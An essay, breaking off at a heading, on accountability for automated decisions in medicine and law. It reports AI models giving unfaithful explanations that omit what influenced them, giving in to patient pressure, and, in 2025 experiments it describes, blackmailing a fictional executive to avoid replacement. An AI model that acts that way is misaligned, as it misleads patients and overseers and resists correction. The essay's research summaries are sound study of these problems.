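# Can automated decision-makers in medicine and law be held accountable?

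## How doctors and judges are held to account

People are accountable for a decision when they have to explain it to others who can question the explanation and impose consequences. Doctors are accountable in this way to their patients and a licensing board, and judges to the parties to a case and a higher court. Computer systems now do part of the work of both professions. Some only advise, while others are automated decision-makers, whose output settles a case, or settles it unless a human steps in. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can hold such a system to account, and about how much that should matter if the system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

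Much of the disagreement depends on what accountability does for people today. This section uses two invented examples of ordinary decisions, both set in the United States. In the first, a man with chronic back pain asks his doctor to renew the opioid painkiller he has taken for two years, and she refuses. In the second, a family court judge hears two days of evidence and awards primary custody of a seven-year-old to the father.

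The patient can start by asking the doctor why she refused him opioids. If she says they are dangerous alongside his sleeping pills, he can tell her that he stopped the pills a month ago, and she may change her mind immediately. If she doesn't, he can get a copy of his records, try another doctor, complain to the licensing board, or sue if the refusal injured him (stopping a long-term opioid abruptly can cause severe withdrawal).

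The mother in the custody case has fewer informal options. She can't phone the judge, because the rules of judicial conduct forbid private conversations with one side. She almost certainly can't sue the judge either, but she can read the judge's reasons, appeal, and return to court to ask for new terms if circumstances change substantially. If the judge turns out to be an old friend of the father, she can ask a court to set the ruling aside.

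### Explaining, questioning, judging

Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The article is about European Union officials, but the definition also covers doctors and judges. The actor is whoever made the decision, and the forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a patient, a licensing board or an appeal court.

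The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what he or she did and, if something went wrong, explains and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor and can challenge both the facts and the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens adds that the actor must have a formal or informal obligation to take part, so a doctor gives an account in this sense to a disciplinary tribunal but not when chatting about a hard case at a dinner party.

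Scholars have argued over whether the definition should include the last stage or whether explanation and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of sanctions, though not their actual use, because that possibility distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. He prefers the looser word "consequences" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish. Consequences can be fines or disciplinary measures, but also bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. The forum may also block or amend the decision itself, which matters a good deal for judges.

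The definition excludes several things that people often call accountability, including consultation and transparency. Consultation happens before a decision, whereas accountability in this sense concerns decisions already made. Transparency is not enough because a hospital that publishes its complication rates has given potential forums useful information, but nobody has yet questioned it. Similarly, an automated system that prints an explanation beside each output has supplied, at best, the material for the first stage of accountability.

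Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the model to AI and is blunter about the last stage: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He gives the example of Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215, under which four of twenty-five elected barons could put a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by armed force. Kun also adds a stage after the sanction, in which someone updates the AI, because he sees better future conduct as the purpose of accountability.

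Kun's chapter shifts from one kind of accountability to another. At the outset, he complains that people cannot question or sanction today's AI. A few pages later, the forum questions "a responsible party" about the AI. In this second relationship, the actor is a human who has to explain the machine, much as a radiologist might have to explain a faulty scanner. A society could routinely hold people accountable for AI in this way without being able to hold the AI itself accountable.

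### Causing harm, paying for it, deserving blame

Accountability is also different from causation, blame and liability. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with no known allergy, and the patient goes into shock. Her prescription caused the harm, and she should explain what happened. But if she checked the patient's history properly, she did nothing wrong and will probably owe nothing. Liability, a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, can exist without blame too. A hospital pays for an employed nurse's mistake even if its managers took every reasonable care. And a person can deserve blame where no court would award damages, as when a doctor refuses a patient a painkiller out of spite and the refusal happens to do the patient good.

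Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that our moral practices contain three kinds of responsibility. He developed the scheme in a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviewed. Attributability concerns character, meaning the stable cares and commitments that an action expresses, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgement. An answerable person can respond when asked why she did one thing instead of another, which presupposes that she could see the reasons for the alternative. Accountability, in Shoemaker's sense, concerns regard for other people. The typical response is anger, through which people demand that the wrongdoer grasp what the injured person went through.

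A spiteful doctor lacks proper regard for patients. A conscientious colleague who misread the evidence on opioids would have shown poor judgement, but anger at her would seem misplaced.

Shoemaker's main evidence for separating the kinds of responsibility is that some people are more responsible in one sense than in another. As Talbert reports his account, psychopaths merit disdain for their cruelty but are poor targets for the other two responses, and some adults with mild intellectual disabilities can be accountable for how they treat others but less than fully answerable for their reasoning. If that is right, a machine might also have some of the relevant capacities and lack others, for example by responding well to reasons but having no regard for anybody.

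Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker, denies that there are three kinds of responsibility. For her, to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. A man is not responsible for his height, for example, because nobody can sensibly demand that he justify it. Her best argument reworks one of Shoemaker's examples, in which George gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary. Martha is privately disappointed, and Shoemaker counts this as mere answerability. When George has affairs, she swings a golf club at him, and Shoemaker counts this as accountability. Smith argues that if Martha finally lost her temper about the flowers, it would be odd for George to acquire a second kind of responsibility, since he has done nothing new. On her view, the affairs differ from the flowers only in being a worse failure.

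This seems persuasive in George's case. But Smith allows in a footnote that legal punishment may have conditions of its own, and doctors and judges answer to institutions as well as to offended individuals. For them, standing by one's reasons remains different from being exposed to a sanction, whether Smith or Shoemaker is right. Shoemaker's "accountability" is also narrower than Bovens's, which includes explaining and questioning. The wider sense is the useful one for public roles. "Answerability" can then mean only being the one whom others can properly ask for the reasons and who must stand by them.

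### What a doctor faces

A doctor answers first to the patient, and much of this happens before treatment. The doctrine of informed consent requires doctors to explain a treatment's significant risks and the alternatives to it. In Britain, since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors have had to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. Many American states use a similar test, while others look to what doctors customarily disclose. By Bovens's strict definition, consent isn't accountability because it comes before the event, but it does make doctors give their reasons while the patient can still act on them. Consent only lets patients refuse treatment, so the man with back pain can't use it to obtain a drug he hasn't been offered.

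American patients have a federal right to copies of their medical records, normally within thirty days. A second doctor, a board or a court can use these records to reconstruct what the first doctor knew and when. A state medical board can then reprimand a doctor, restrict her practice, or suspend or revoke her licence. Bovens uses medicine as his example of individual accountability. When a large organisation does harm, outsiders often can't tell who contributed what, which he calls the problem of many hands. A medical tribunal deals with this problem by trying to establish how far the physician's own performance met professional standards.

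To win a malpractice suit, a patient has to show that the doctor owed the patient care, that the doctor fell below the standard of competent practice, that this caused an injury, and that the injury can support damages. A bad result alone doesn't prove any of the first three. Usually another doctor has to testify about the standard. An insurer generally pays any award, but insurers must report malpractice payments to a federal data bank that hospitals consult before they let a doctor practise there.

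### What a judge faces

Judges explain their rulings in writing or from the bench. In custody cases, many states require them to make findings on listed factors, such as each parent's history of caring for the child. The reasons are addressed to the parents, but they also make an appeal possible, since a higher court can't review a ruling without knowing the reasons for it.

The review is narrower than a rehearing. Appeal courts generally leave it to the trial judge to decide which witness to believe, and they overturn a custody award only if the judge got the law wrong, made findings that the evidence can't support, or went outside the range of reasonable choices. The mother may therefore lose even if every appeal judge would have decided the case differently.

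Other controls concern the judge personally. Judges must step aside from a case, or "recuse" themselves, when someone could reasonably question their impartiality. Every American state has a commission that investigates judicial misconduct. Outcomes range from a private warning to removal, but the commissions routinely dismiss complaints that amount to disagreement with a ruling. Voters can remove judges in many states. Federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour, and Congress has removed only a few by impeachment.

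Judges almost never have to pay damages for their decisions. The leading American case on this immunity is *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). An Indiana judge approved a mother's petition to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or anyone to represent the girl, who went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She learned years later that she had been sterilised, after she had married and failed to conceive. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge, because approving the petition was a judicial act within his court's general jurisdiction. The usual defence of this immunity is that judges could not decide freely if they feared a lawsuit from every losing party.

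Doctors are mostly held to account personally, after the harm, by having to pay compensation or by a threat to their licence. When a judge gets a decision wrong, the remedy is mostly for an appeal court to reverse it, and the judge stays in the job. This is partly because rulings such as custody orders can be reversed, while some medical outcomes, such as amputations, are permanent.

How doctors and judges are held to account also depends on what anyone can find out afterwards. If the patient goes into withdrawal, that is evidence about the refusal. Nobody will ever see how the seven-year-old would have grown up with her mother, so a higher court has little to examine except the reasons and the procedure. Doctors owe reasons too, though. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter on what AI design can learn from institutions, Boer and Sileno (2026) observe that nobody asks a phone to justify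 recognising a face, whereas a patient who hears that he has appendicitis naturally asks why. He has to decide about surgery today, though the diagnosis may not be checkable until next week.

### The argument against machines in these roles

Some people hold that nobody who escapes all this should be a doctor or a judge, and that machines escape it. The claim draws on several writers, and set out in full it runs like this:

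1. An occupant of a role such as doctor or judge must be negotiable, punishable and able to be party to contracts.
2. Machines are not negotiable, not punishable and not able to be party to contracts.
3. So machines cannot fill such roles.

"Negotiable" means that the decision can change in response to reasons and that the people whom the role affects can get its terms revised. A role here is a social position with duties, powers and ways of being called to account, whoever fills it. This definition makes the conclusion narrower than it may look. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, accepts that robots can perform tasks inside institutions but denies that they occupy institutional roles, which carry moral rights and duties. He argues from a different ground, that existing robots are not moral agents, but his distinction is helpful here. A machine that reads scans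 does one of a radiologist's tasks, and the argument is about whether it could hold the radiologist's role.

The form of the argument favours its defenders. According to Premise 1, the role requires all three capacities, so a machine that lacks any one of them can't fill it. A critic therefore has to show, for each capacity, either that the role doesn't require it or that a machine can have it.

Premise 1 would fail if some humans who do the job perfectly well turned out to lack a capacity it requires. Judicial immunity is already a problem for one version of the premise: if "punishable" meant "liable to pay damages", most judges would be unfit for office. The premise would also fail if somebody else could supply the missing capacity, such as a company that holds the machine's licence and pays for its errors. And if machines made far fewer harmful errors, and insisting on a punishable human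 led to more deaths, accountability would look like one consideration among others rather than a requirement for the role. Comparisons of error rates are relevant here, and they should be easier to make in medicine than in law.

Experiments can test negotiability more directly than the rest of premise 2. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, writes that, as far as we know, only humans can negotiate an explicit concept of responsibility. She wrote that before chatbots would discuss responsibility with anyone who asked, so fluent talk is no longer enough to show that a system can negotiate it. A better test is to give a system a relevant new fact, like the abandoned sleeping pills, and see whether its decision changes, then to insist without offering a new reason and see whether the decision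 holds. A system that passed both tests would count against only the first part of the premise. For the second part, the question to ask comes from Boer and Sileno: when someone contests an automated decision, how does the complaint reach a party with the power to revise it?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that any participant in a system of responsibility must respond to its penalties. People do because they mind losing years of life, income and rank. Evidence that a penalty reliably changed a machine's later conduct would count against this view, as would a good argument that minding is unnecessary. Companies are a precedent for penalizing something that feels nothing, but Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, argues that fining a company works only to the extent that the humans who control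 it suffer. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as an adjustable bundle of obligations that a society could assign to an AI so that there is something to sanction.

The contract premise is the most vulnerable to a change in the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system yet has legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in one's own name, but a legislature could change that by statute. Whether this would help is a separate question. The premise might also be irrelevant to the half of the argument about judges, because a judge has no contract with the parents in a custody case and is bound instead by an oath and the law of the office.

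### Adviser, sign-off, sole decider

In practice, the argument matters more for some uses of the machine than for others. A simple way to sort these uses is by what happens if the human does nothing.

When a machine only advises, nothing happens until a person makes a decision. American courts use software such as COMPAS this way. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge considers the score at a bail hearing or at sentencing. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes this practice. The judge still holds the role and must give reasons for the decision. The numbered argument doesn't apply to this arrangement, although a defendant may fairly wonder how a judge can stand by a score she can't explain.

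When an automated system is the sole decider, its decision takes effect without human approval, so the argument about accountability applies fully. Governments have been wary of using such systems in court. After misleading press reports about a "robot judge", Estonia's justice ministry said it was not developing one, for small claims or anything else.

Human sign-off lies in between, with the machine producing a decision that takes effect only after a person approves it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), a study of which jobs AI may change, has a category for work in which a human must "own the decision and bear the consequences" even if AI did all the analysis. Its examples include a physician signing a diagnosis and a judge issuing a ruling. The category describes a social and legal expectation and gives no evidence about how closely people check what they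 sign.

Sign-off fully satisfies the first premise on paper, because the signer can argue, lose her licence and make contracts. But a doctor who approves three hundred machine-written refusals in an afternoon can't have weighed each one, and she will have to look up the reason if the man with back pain asks why she turned him down.

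## Can a machine give reasons and change its decision?

People can challenge a decision itself or the rules behind it. The man with back pain challenges the decision when he tells his doctor that he has stopped his sleeping pills. He would challenge the rules if he joined other patients in pressing the medical board for looser guidance on opioids. The word "negotiable" covers both kinds of challenge, and a machine might allow only one.

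### What a challenge needs

People who want to challenge a decision need to know about it and, ideally, whether a machine made it. They also need the reasons, a chance to reply, a record of what went into the decision, and someone with the power to reverse it.

An institution can provide much of this itself. A hospital can send out notices and appoint a doctor to hear complaints. Software can also keep a fuller record than people do, since it can store every input and the exact version of the program, whereas a doctor's notes contain only what she thought worth writing down. Giving reasons and responding to a person's reply are harder, because they depend on how the machine works.

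In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argue that a useful explanation should let an outsider work out how far a particular input affected the result. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The mother in the custody case might ask whether she would have won if the father had earned less. They add that explanations take time, so people usually owe one only when the decision affects somebody else, finding an error would bring some benefit, and there is some reason to suspect one. For the time being, they would hold AI to a standard of explanation similar to the one the law applies to people.

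The chance to reply has a further justification in court. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that adjudication is distinctive because the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) infer from this that if machines can't respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms. Few people would say the same of medicine, where a correct diagnosis is still good even if nobody argued about it.

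### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Suppose a clinic lets a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, decide on repeat prescriptions, and it refuses to renew a man's opioids, giving his sleeping pills as the reason. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the output. If the model's reason is faithful, proof that he has stopped taking the pills should change the decision. Otherwise, he may send proof and be refused again for a different stated reason.

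Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A common test of this reasoning is to add a hint to a question, select the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models could follow such hints without mentioning them. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also rationalised their answers after the fact on ordinary questions with no added hint, at rates that varied widely between models, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts.

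*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test of whether the reasoning of several families of models included the hints that influenced their answers. One automatic grader rated the reasoning faithful in 69.7% of cases, and another in 82.6%. Much of the disagreement was over hints in favour of agreeing with somebody, on which the graders differed by 43 percentage points. In every family, the models' reasoning included social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The hints also appeared more often in the models' preliminary working than in their answers, so a patient who saw only the answer would miss some of what had influenced it.

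A model's later explanation of its decision may not reveal what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a thought in a model's reasoning that led it to leave something out of its answer, then asked why it had done so. The planted thoughts clearly changed the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned them. When the planted thought was extreme, one large model, Qwen3-235B, disclosed it only 17.9% of the time, and across the models most queries produced almost no disclosure. The set-up is artificial, since clinics don't plant thoughts in their software, but a patient who asks why he was turned down is asking for the same kind of explanation.

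*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its experiments, each question opened with a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured an answer the model had not originally chosen. The hint might direct the model to real grounds for that answer. Similarly, a doctor whose colleague mentions lupus may look again at a rash, be persuaded by it, and record the rash without mentioning the colleague. Her notes are incomplete, but they give a real reason for her diagnosis. The experiments used small and medium-sized models, so they don't settle how the largest ones behave.

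In medicine, a machine's convincing reasons may reveal little about how it reached its answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports scores for ten models on hospital cases, covering 3,033 combinations of case and model. The quality of the diagnosis and the quality of the stated reasoning had a correlation of 0.85. The paper's conclusion that this rules out superficial pattern-matching seems too strong, because the scoring rewarded reasoning that matched an expert panel's. A model that reached the diagnosis by a shortcut and then wrote a textbook justification would have scored just as well.

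*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasoning caused its answers, using 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Correct answers often depended less on the stated reasoning than wrong answers did. This may be because the model can produce some correct answers without the steps it writes down. Those steps may still be a sound justification, but disproving one of them wouldn't necessarily change the answer.

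*Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, describes a test closer to what a patient needs. The tester changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the output changes accordingly. A hospital could run this test before buying a system and again after any complaint. Developers can also train models to do better on such tests, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another.

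### Giving in too easily

A system that changes its decision whenever somebody objects isn't negotiable in any useful sense. If the man merely repeats his request a third time, the doctor learns nothing new about the danger. Language models tend to agree with the user against the evidence, a behavior researchers call sycophancy.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models as clinicians while a patient pressed a mistaken belief about the diagnosis over three turns. The models switched to the patient's diagnosis 32.1% of the time when it was close to the correct one, and 23.2% of the time on average across three levels of plausibility. Eight of the nine resisted better as the belief became less plausible, so the medical content still had some influence on their decisions. But models sometimes switched to a diagnosis that the patient hadn't proposed, which is hard to describe as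 persuasion. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, though they also gave in sometimes.

Other tests have produced much lower rates. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic answers to 5.5% of questions about symptoms and diagnosis, and a slightly lower rate when the models had source material. The rate depended more on the question than on the model. In conversations of several turns, a question one standard deviation riskier than average multiplied the odds of a sycophantic answer by about 16, while a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than average multiplied them by 5.6. A hospital therefore can't learn much from a model's average score if its patients ask the riskier questions.

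Larger models are less likely to give in to pressure. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a trial of 20 model configurations on ten patient records, with five levels of pressure, the highest being a claim that a named doctor had verified the disputed entry. The smaller models failed more often as the pressure rose, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 gave in only occasionally. Occasional failures would be acceptable in one doctor, but patients can share wording that works on a model, and it may work in every clinic that uses the same software.

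Forged evidence is a different problem from insistence. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which fabricated sources made medical models more sycophantic when they came with the question, but less so once the model had answered. A decision-maker that responds to reasons should take a new document seriously, so it also needs some way to check the document. In court, the opposing lawyer does much of this checking. When a patient says he has stopped taking his sleeping pills, there is no opposing lawyer, so the doctor has to check the pharmacy records herself.

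Sycophancy tests measure only half of what the role requires, because a system that never changed its decisions would get a perfect score. Testers also have to give the same system cases where a relevant new fact should change its decision.

### Doctors and judges rationalise too

Human reasons have similar weaknesses. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about what caused their own choices. In one of their studies, which was in effect a hint test on people, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason.

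Doctors also yield to pressure. In a trial that Kravitz and colleagues published in 2005, actors visited American doctors and described a mild adjustment disorder, for which there was little evidence that antidepressants help. The doctors prescribed an antidepressant to 10% of the actors who asked for no drug and 55% of those who asked for a particular brand.

Judges have some protection from the charge of rationalising, because an appeal court asks whether the written reasons justify the ruling and doesn't need to know what the judge was thinking. The reasons also commit the judge to some extent in later cases. If she counts a parent's long working hours against him this week, she will have to explain why if she disregards the same hours for another parent next week.

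A clinic could treat a machine's reasons in the same way, and it would then matter less whether they reflect how the machine actually reached its decision. But this only works if a decision is overturned when its stated reasons don't hold up. Someone would need the power to overturn the model's refusal of the man, even if the model would refuse him again for a different reason.

One advantage of machines is that testers can rerun them. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a judge for racial bias by giving her the same case again with only the defendant's race changed. Testers can easily do this with software if its owner allows it.

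### A secret score in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how a software company can keep a defendant from learning the reasons for his risk score. Eric Loomis denied any part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, one of them attempting to flee a police officer. COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. Loomis couldn't find out how the software weighed his information because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret.

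The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report and argue that the score was wrong. But this mostly lets a defendant correct the inputs. If the software had given far too much weight to an old arrest, neither Loomis nor the judge could have known.

The court did bar judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had questioned whether it rated too many minority offenders as high-risk.

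After the sentencing, the judge said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court relied on this statement, though Nisbett and Wilson's work casts doubt on such claims and there was no way to test this one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

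### A phone contract in Vienna

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are where a contract requires such a decision, where the person explicitly consents, or where legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

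A business can't avoid the article simply by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. The law firm Arthur Cox explains the ruling in its briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

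The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a person subject to an automated decision can find out about it. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract at ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

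The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her data would have led to a different result.

If a language model refuses someone and then writes a clear rationale, that rationale may not satisfy the words "actually applied" unless someone has shown that it reflects how the model reached its decision. The Court's suggestion about different data is safer, because a regulator can change the data, rerun the system and see whether the decision changes.

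Secrecy is no longer a complete answer either. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Under a rule like this, Northpointe's weights would have had to go at least to a judge. (The GDPR itself doesn't cover criminal sentencing, which comes under a separate EU directive.)

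### Would a hearing help?

Some reasons emerge only when people have a chance to speak. The small study *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared a language model's analysis with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In a case about a Turkish prison, the model and the Court reached different conclusions on whether the authorities had acted lawfully, possibly because the Court had relied on the parties' submissions, which the model didn't have. The model also missed that prisons need a workable security system, which the judges seem to have taken for granted.

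Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people would regard a hearing before a machine as a real hearing. They gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who sought either a refund for a camera, bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and who always lost. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

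Participants rated algorithms 0.47 points less fair than humans. A hearing added 0.30 points and an understandable decision added 0.31. When the experiment was repeated with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 and the gains were 0.29 and 0.30. The gains were about as large for algorithms as for humans. Participants thought an algorithm that held a hearing and reached an understandable decision was about as fair as a human who did neither, but when both held hearings, they still rated the human as fairer.

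The researchers also asked why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%, while the feeling that John had been able to voice his arguments accounted for only 2.0%. These percentages depend on strong statistical assumptions that the researchers say they can't verify. If the percentages are roughly right, evidence that machines make fewer errors would do more to persuade people than giving the machines a more sympathetic manner.

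Later experiments also tested decisions made jointly by a human and an AI. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) again found that people saw AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated joint decisions much like human ones.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found the same in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, closed the gap, though only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

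All this concerns how fair a procedure seems. Participants in the 2022 experiments were simply told that the algorithm could assess John's credibility and emotions from his speech. People may value a hearing before a machine because they assume that the hearing can change the outcome. A court that held such hearings without checking that assumption would be misleading them.

### Changing the rules

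People affected by a role mostly change its terms through institutions. *Montgomery*, the British case on informed consent, began with one woman's claim over the birth of her son, and it changed what every doctor in the country must disclose. CK's dispute over a ten-euro phone contract had a similar effect on automated decisions across the EU. Neither change required the original decision-maker's agreement, so if this counts as renegotiating a role, the machine doesn't have to take part in the negotiation.

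But the complaint has to reach someone who can alter the machine. In the Wisconsin case that was Northpointe, which was not a party. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could say how judges should use the scores, and it wanted the warnings updated as new evidence came in, but the scoring method did not change.

Once the right people are involved, changing a machine's rules can be much faster than changing a profession's. Thousands of British doctors had to learn what *Montgomery* required of them, whereas a developer can update every copy of a program overnight. Developers can also do this without being asked, so the man with back pain might find that the software now applies a stricter opioid policy that no medical board discussed.

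A patient and his doctor can agree on terms that suit his case. For example, they might agree that she will keep prescribing for six weeks while he reduces the dose, and that he will come in every two weeks. If the withdrawal is worse than they expected, they can reduce the dose more slowly. A machine could make and change such an arrangement only if its operator had given it that much discretion.

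## Can a machine be punished?

Suppose the clinic's language model overlooks a pharmacy record and cuts off the man's opioids without warning, causing him a week of severe withdrawal. The medical board could discipline a doctor who was this careless. People can do comparable things to software. A court could fine it if it had money of its own, the clinic could suspend it, and the developer could retrain or delete it.

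Whether these measures would serve the purposes of punishment depends on what those purposes are. Philosophers of law have mostly defended punishment on four grounds: it deters people from doing wrong, prevents offenders from reoffending, gives wrongdoers what they deserve (retribution), and publicly condemns what they did.

### Stopping it from happening again

Prevention is the easiest aim of punishment to achieve with a machine. A surgeon who develops a tremor has to stop operating, although nobody blames her for it, and stopping protects her patients whether or not she minds. Switching off a faulty model protects a clinic's patients in the same way.

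Retraining a model can also prevent a repeat, and it may be more effective than reprimanding a doctor. But a retrained model may check pharmacy records in the cases its developer tested and still skip them in others, so someone has to test it again before it goes back into use.

Deletion is permanent only if somebody can find every copy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. This was possible because the company held the models itself. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, regulators cannot recall every copy.

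### The price of a shortcut

To work, a fine must be large enough to make somebody want to avoid another. If a firm gains B from a shortcut, and regulators catch it with probability p and then impose a loss of S, its expected loss is pS. A firm that cares only about money will be deterred only if pS exceeds B.

Say the firm that supplies the clinic's model can save $200,000 by not testing a new version, and regulators catch 5% of firms that do this. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed $4 million ($200,000 divided by 0.05). Suppose the law instead makes the model itself pay, out of a $1 million fund that the firm has set aside for it. A court can't take more than the fund holds, so the expected loss is at most $50,000. Even if the firm treats the fund's losses as its own, it gains at least $150,000 on average by skipping the test.

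Economists call someone who can't pay the full penalty "judgment-proof". Regulators could address this by catching more than 20% of offenders, since the $1 million would then be enough. They could also pursue the firm, if it has more money than the fund.

A doctor who loses her licence can lose future earnings as well as savings. If she earns $300,000 a year and has twenty years left to work, she could lose up to $6 million. Suspending a product can have a similar effect on a firm. If the model brings in $3 million a year in profit, a two-year suspension costs $6 million, and a 5% chance of suspension is an expected loss of $300,000, which is more than the firm saved. This only works if the firm can't relaunch the same model under another name.

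These threats can work even if the model feels nothing, because the firm's owners and managers mind them, as Bryson says of companies in general. Deterring the model itself is a stranger idea. A developer could tell the model that mistakes will lead to its deletion, and this might make it more careful. But the warning would then work like any other instruction, and it would be just as effective if nobody ever carried it out.

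Threatening to replace a model could also backfire. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported experiments in which language models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. The models acted to avoid being replaced, whether or not they felt anything. A model used in a clinic might hide its mistakes for the same reason, as frightened doctors sometimes do.

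### Dennett's Superman

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a machine's invulnerability made it unfit to make promises. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) recalls asking his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, rather than for a human owner. The difficulty was that the robot had to have, and deserve, the legal status of a morally responsible agent, not that it had to understand the clauses.

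Dennett first considers what would happen if the robot broke its promise. Jail would barely inconvenience it, unless somebody had built in a craving to wander that it couldn't switch off. Dismantling it wouldn't kill it if its software survived elsewhere. Dennett writes that robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". He imagines people who back themselves up every week. They could dive off a high bridge on Saturday, be restored on Sunday from Friday night's copy, and enjoy a video of the dive.

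The point about backups is the weaker part of this argument, because a court could order every copy destroyed, and the loss would be final if the order were carried out. But this would penalize the machine only if it had something at stake in continuing to exist, and Dennett's case rests on his view that ordinary robots have no such stake.

Also, a promise can probably be credible even when breaking it wouldn't hurt whoever made it. A patient believes his doctor when she says she'll ring on Friday mostly because she has always rung before. He probably hasn't considered what he could do to her if she forgot. A machine with a long record of keeping its commitments would give him similar grounds for trust. Dennett's point is stronger once a promise has been broken, because a good record doesn't help the person to whom it was made. But that person may need compensation, which someone other than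 the machine can provide. Dennett himself proposed licensing the operators of AI systems, as society licenses pharmacists and crane operators, and making them post a bond (money they forfeit if things go wrong).

### Does punishment have to hurt?

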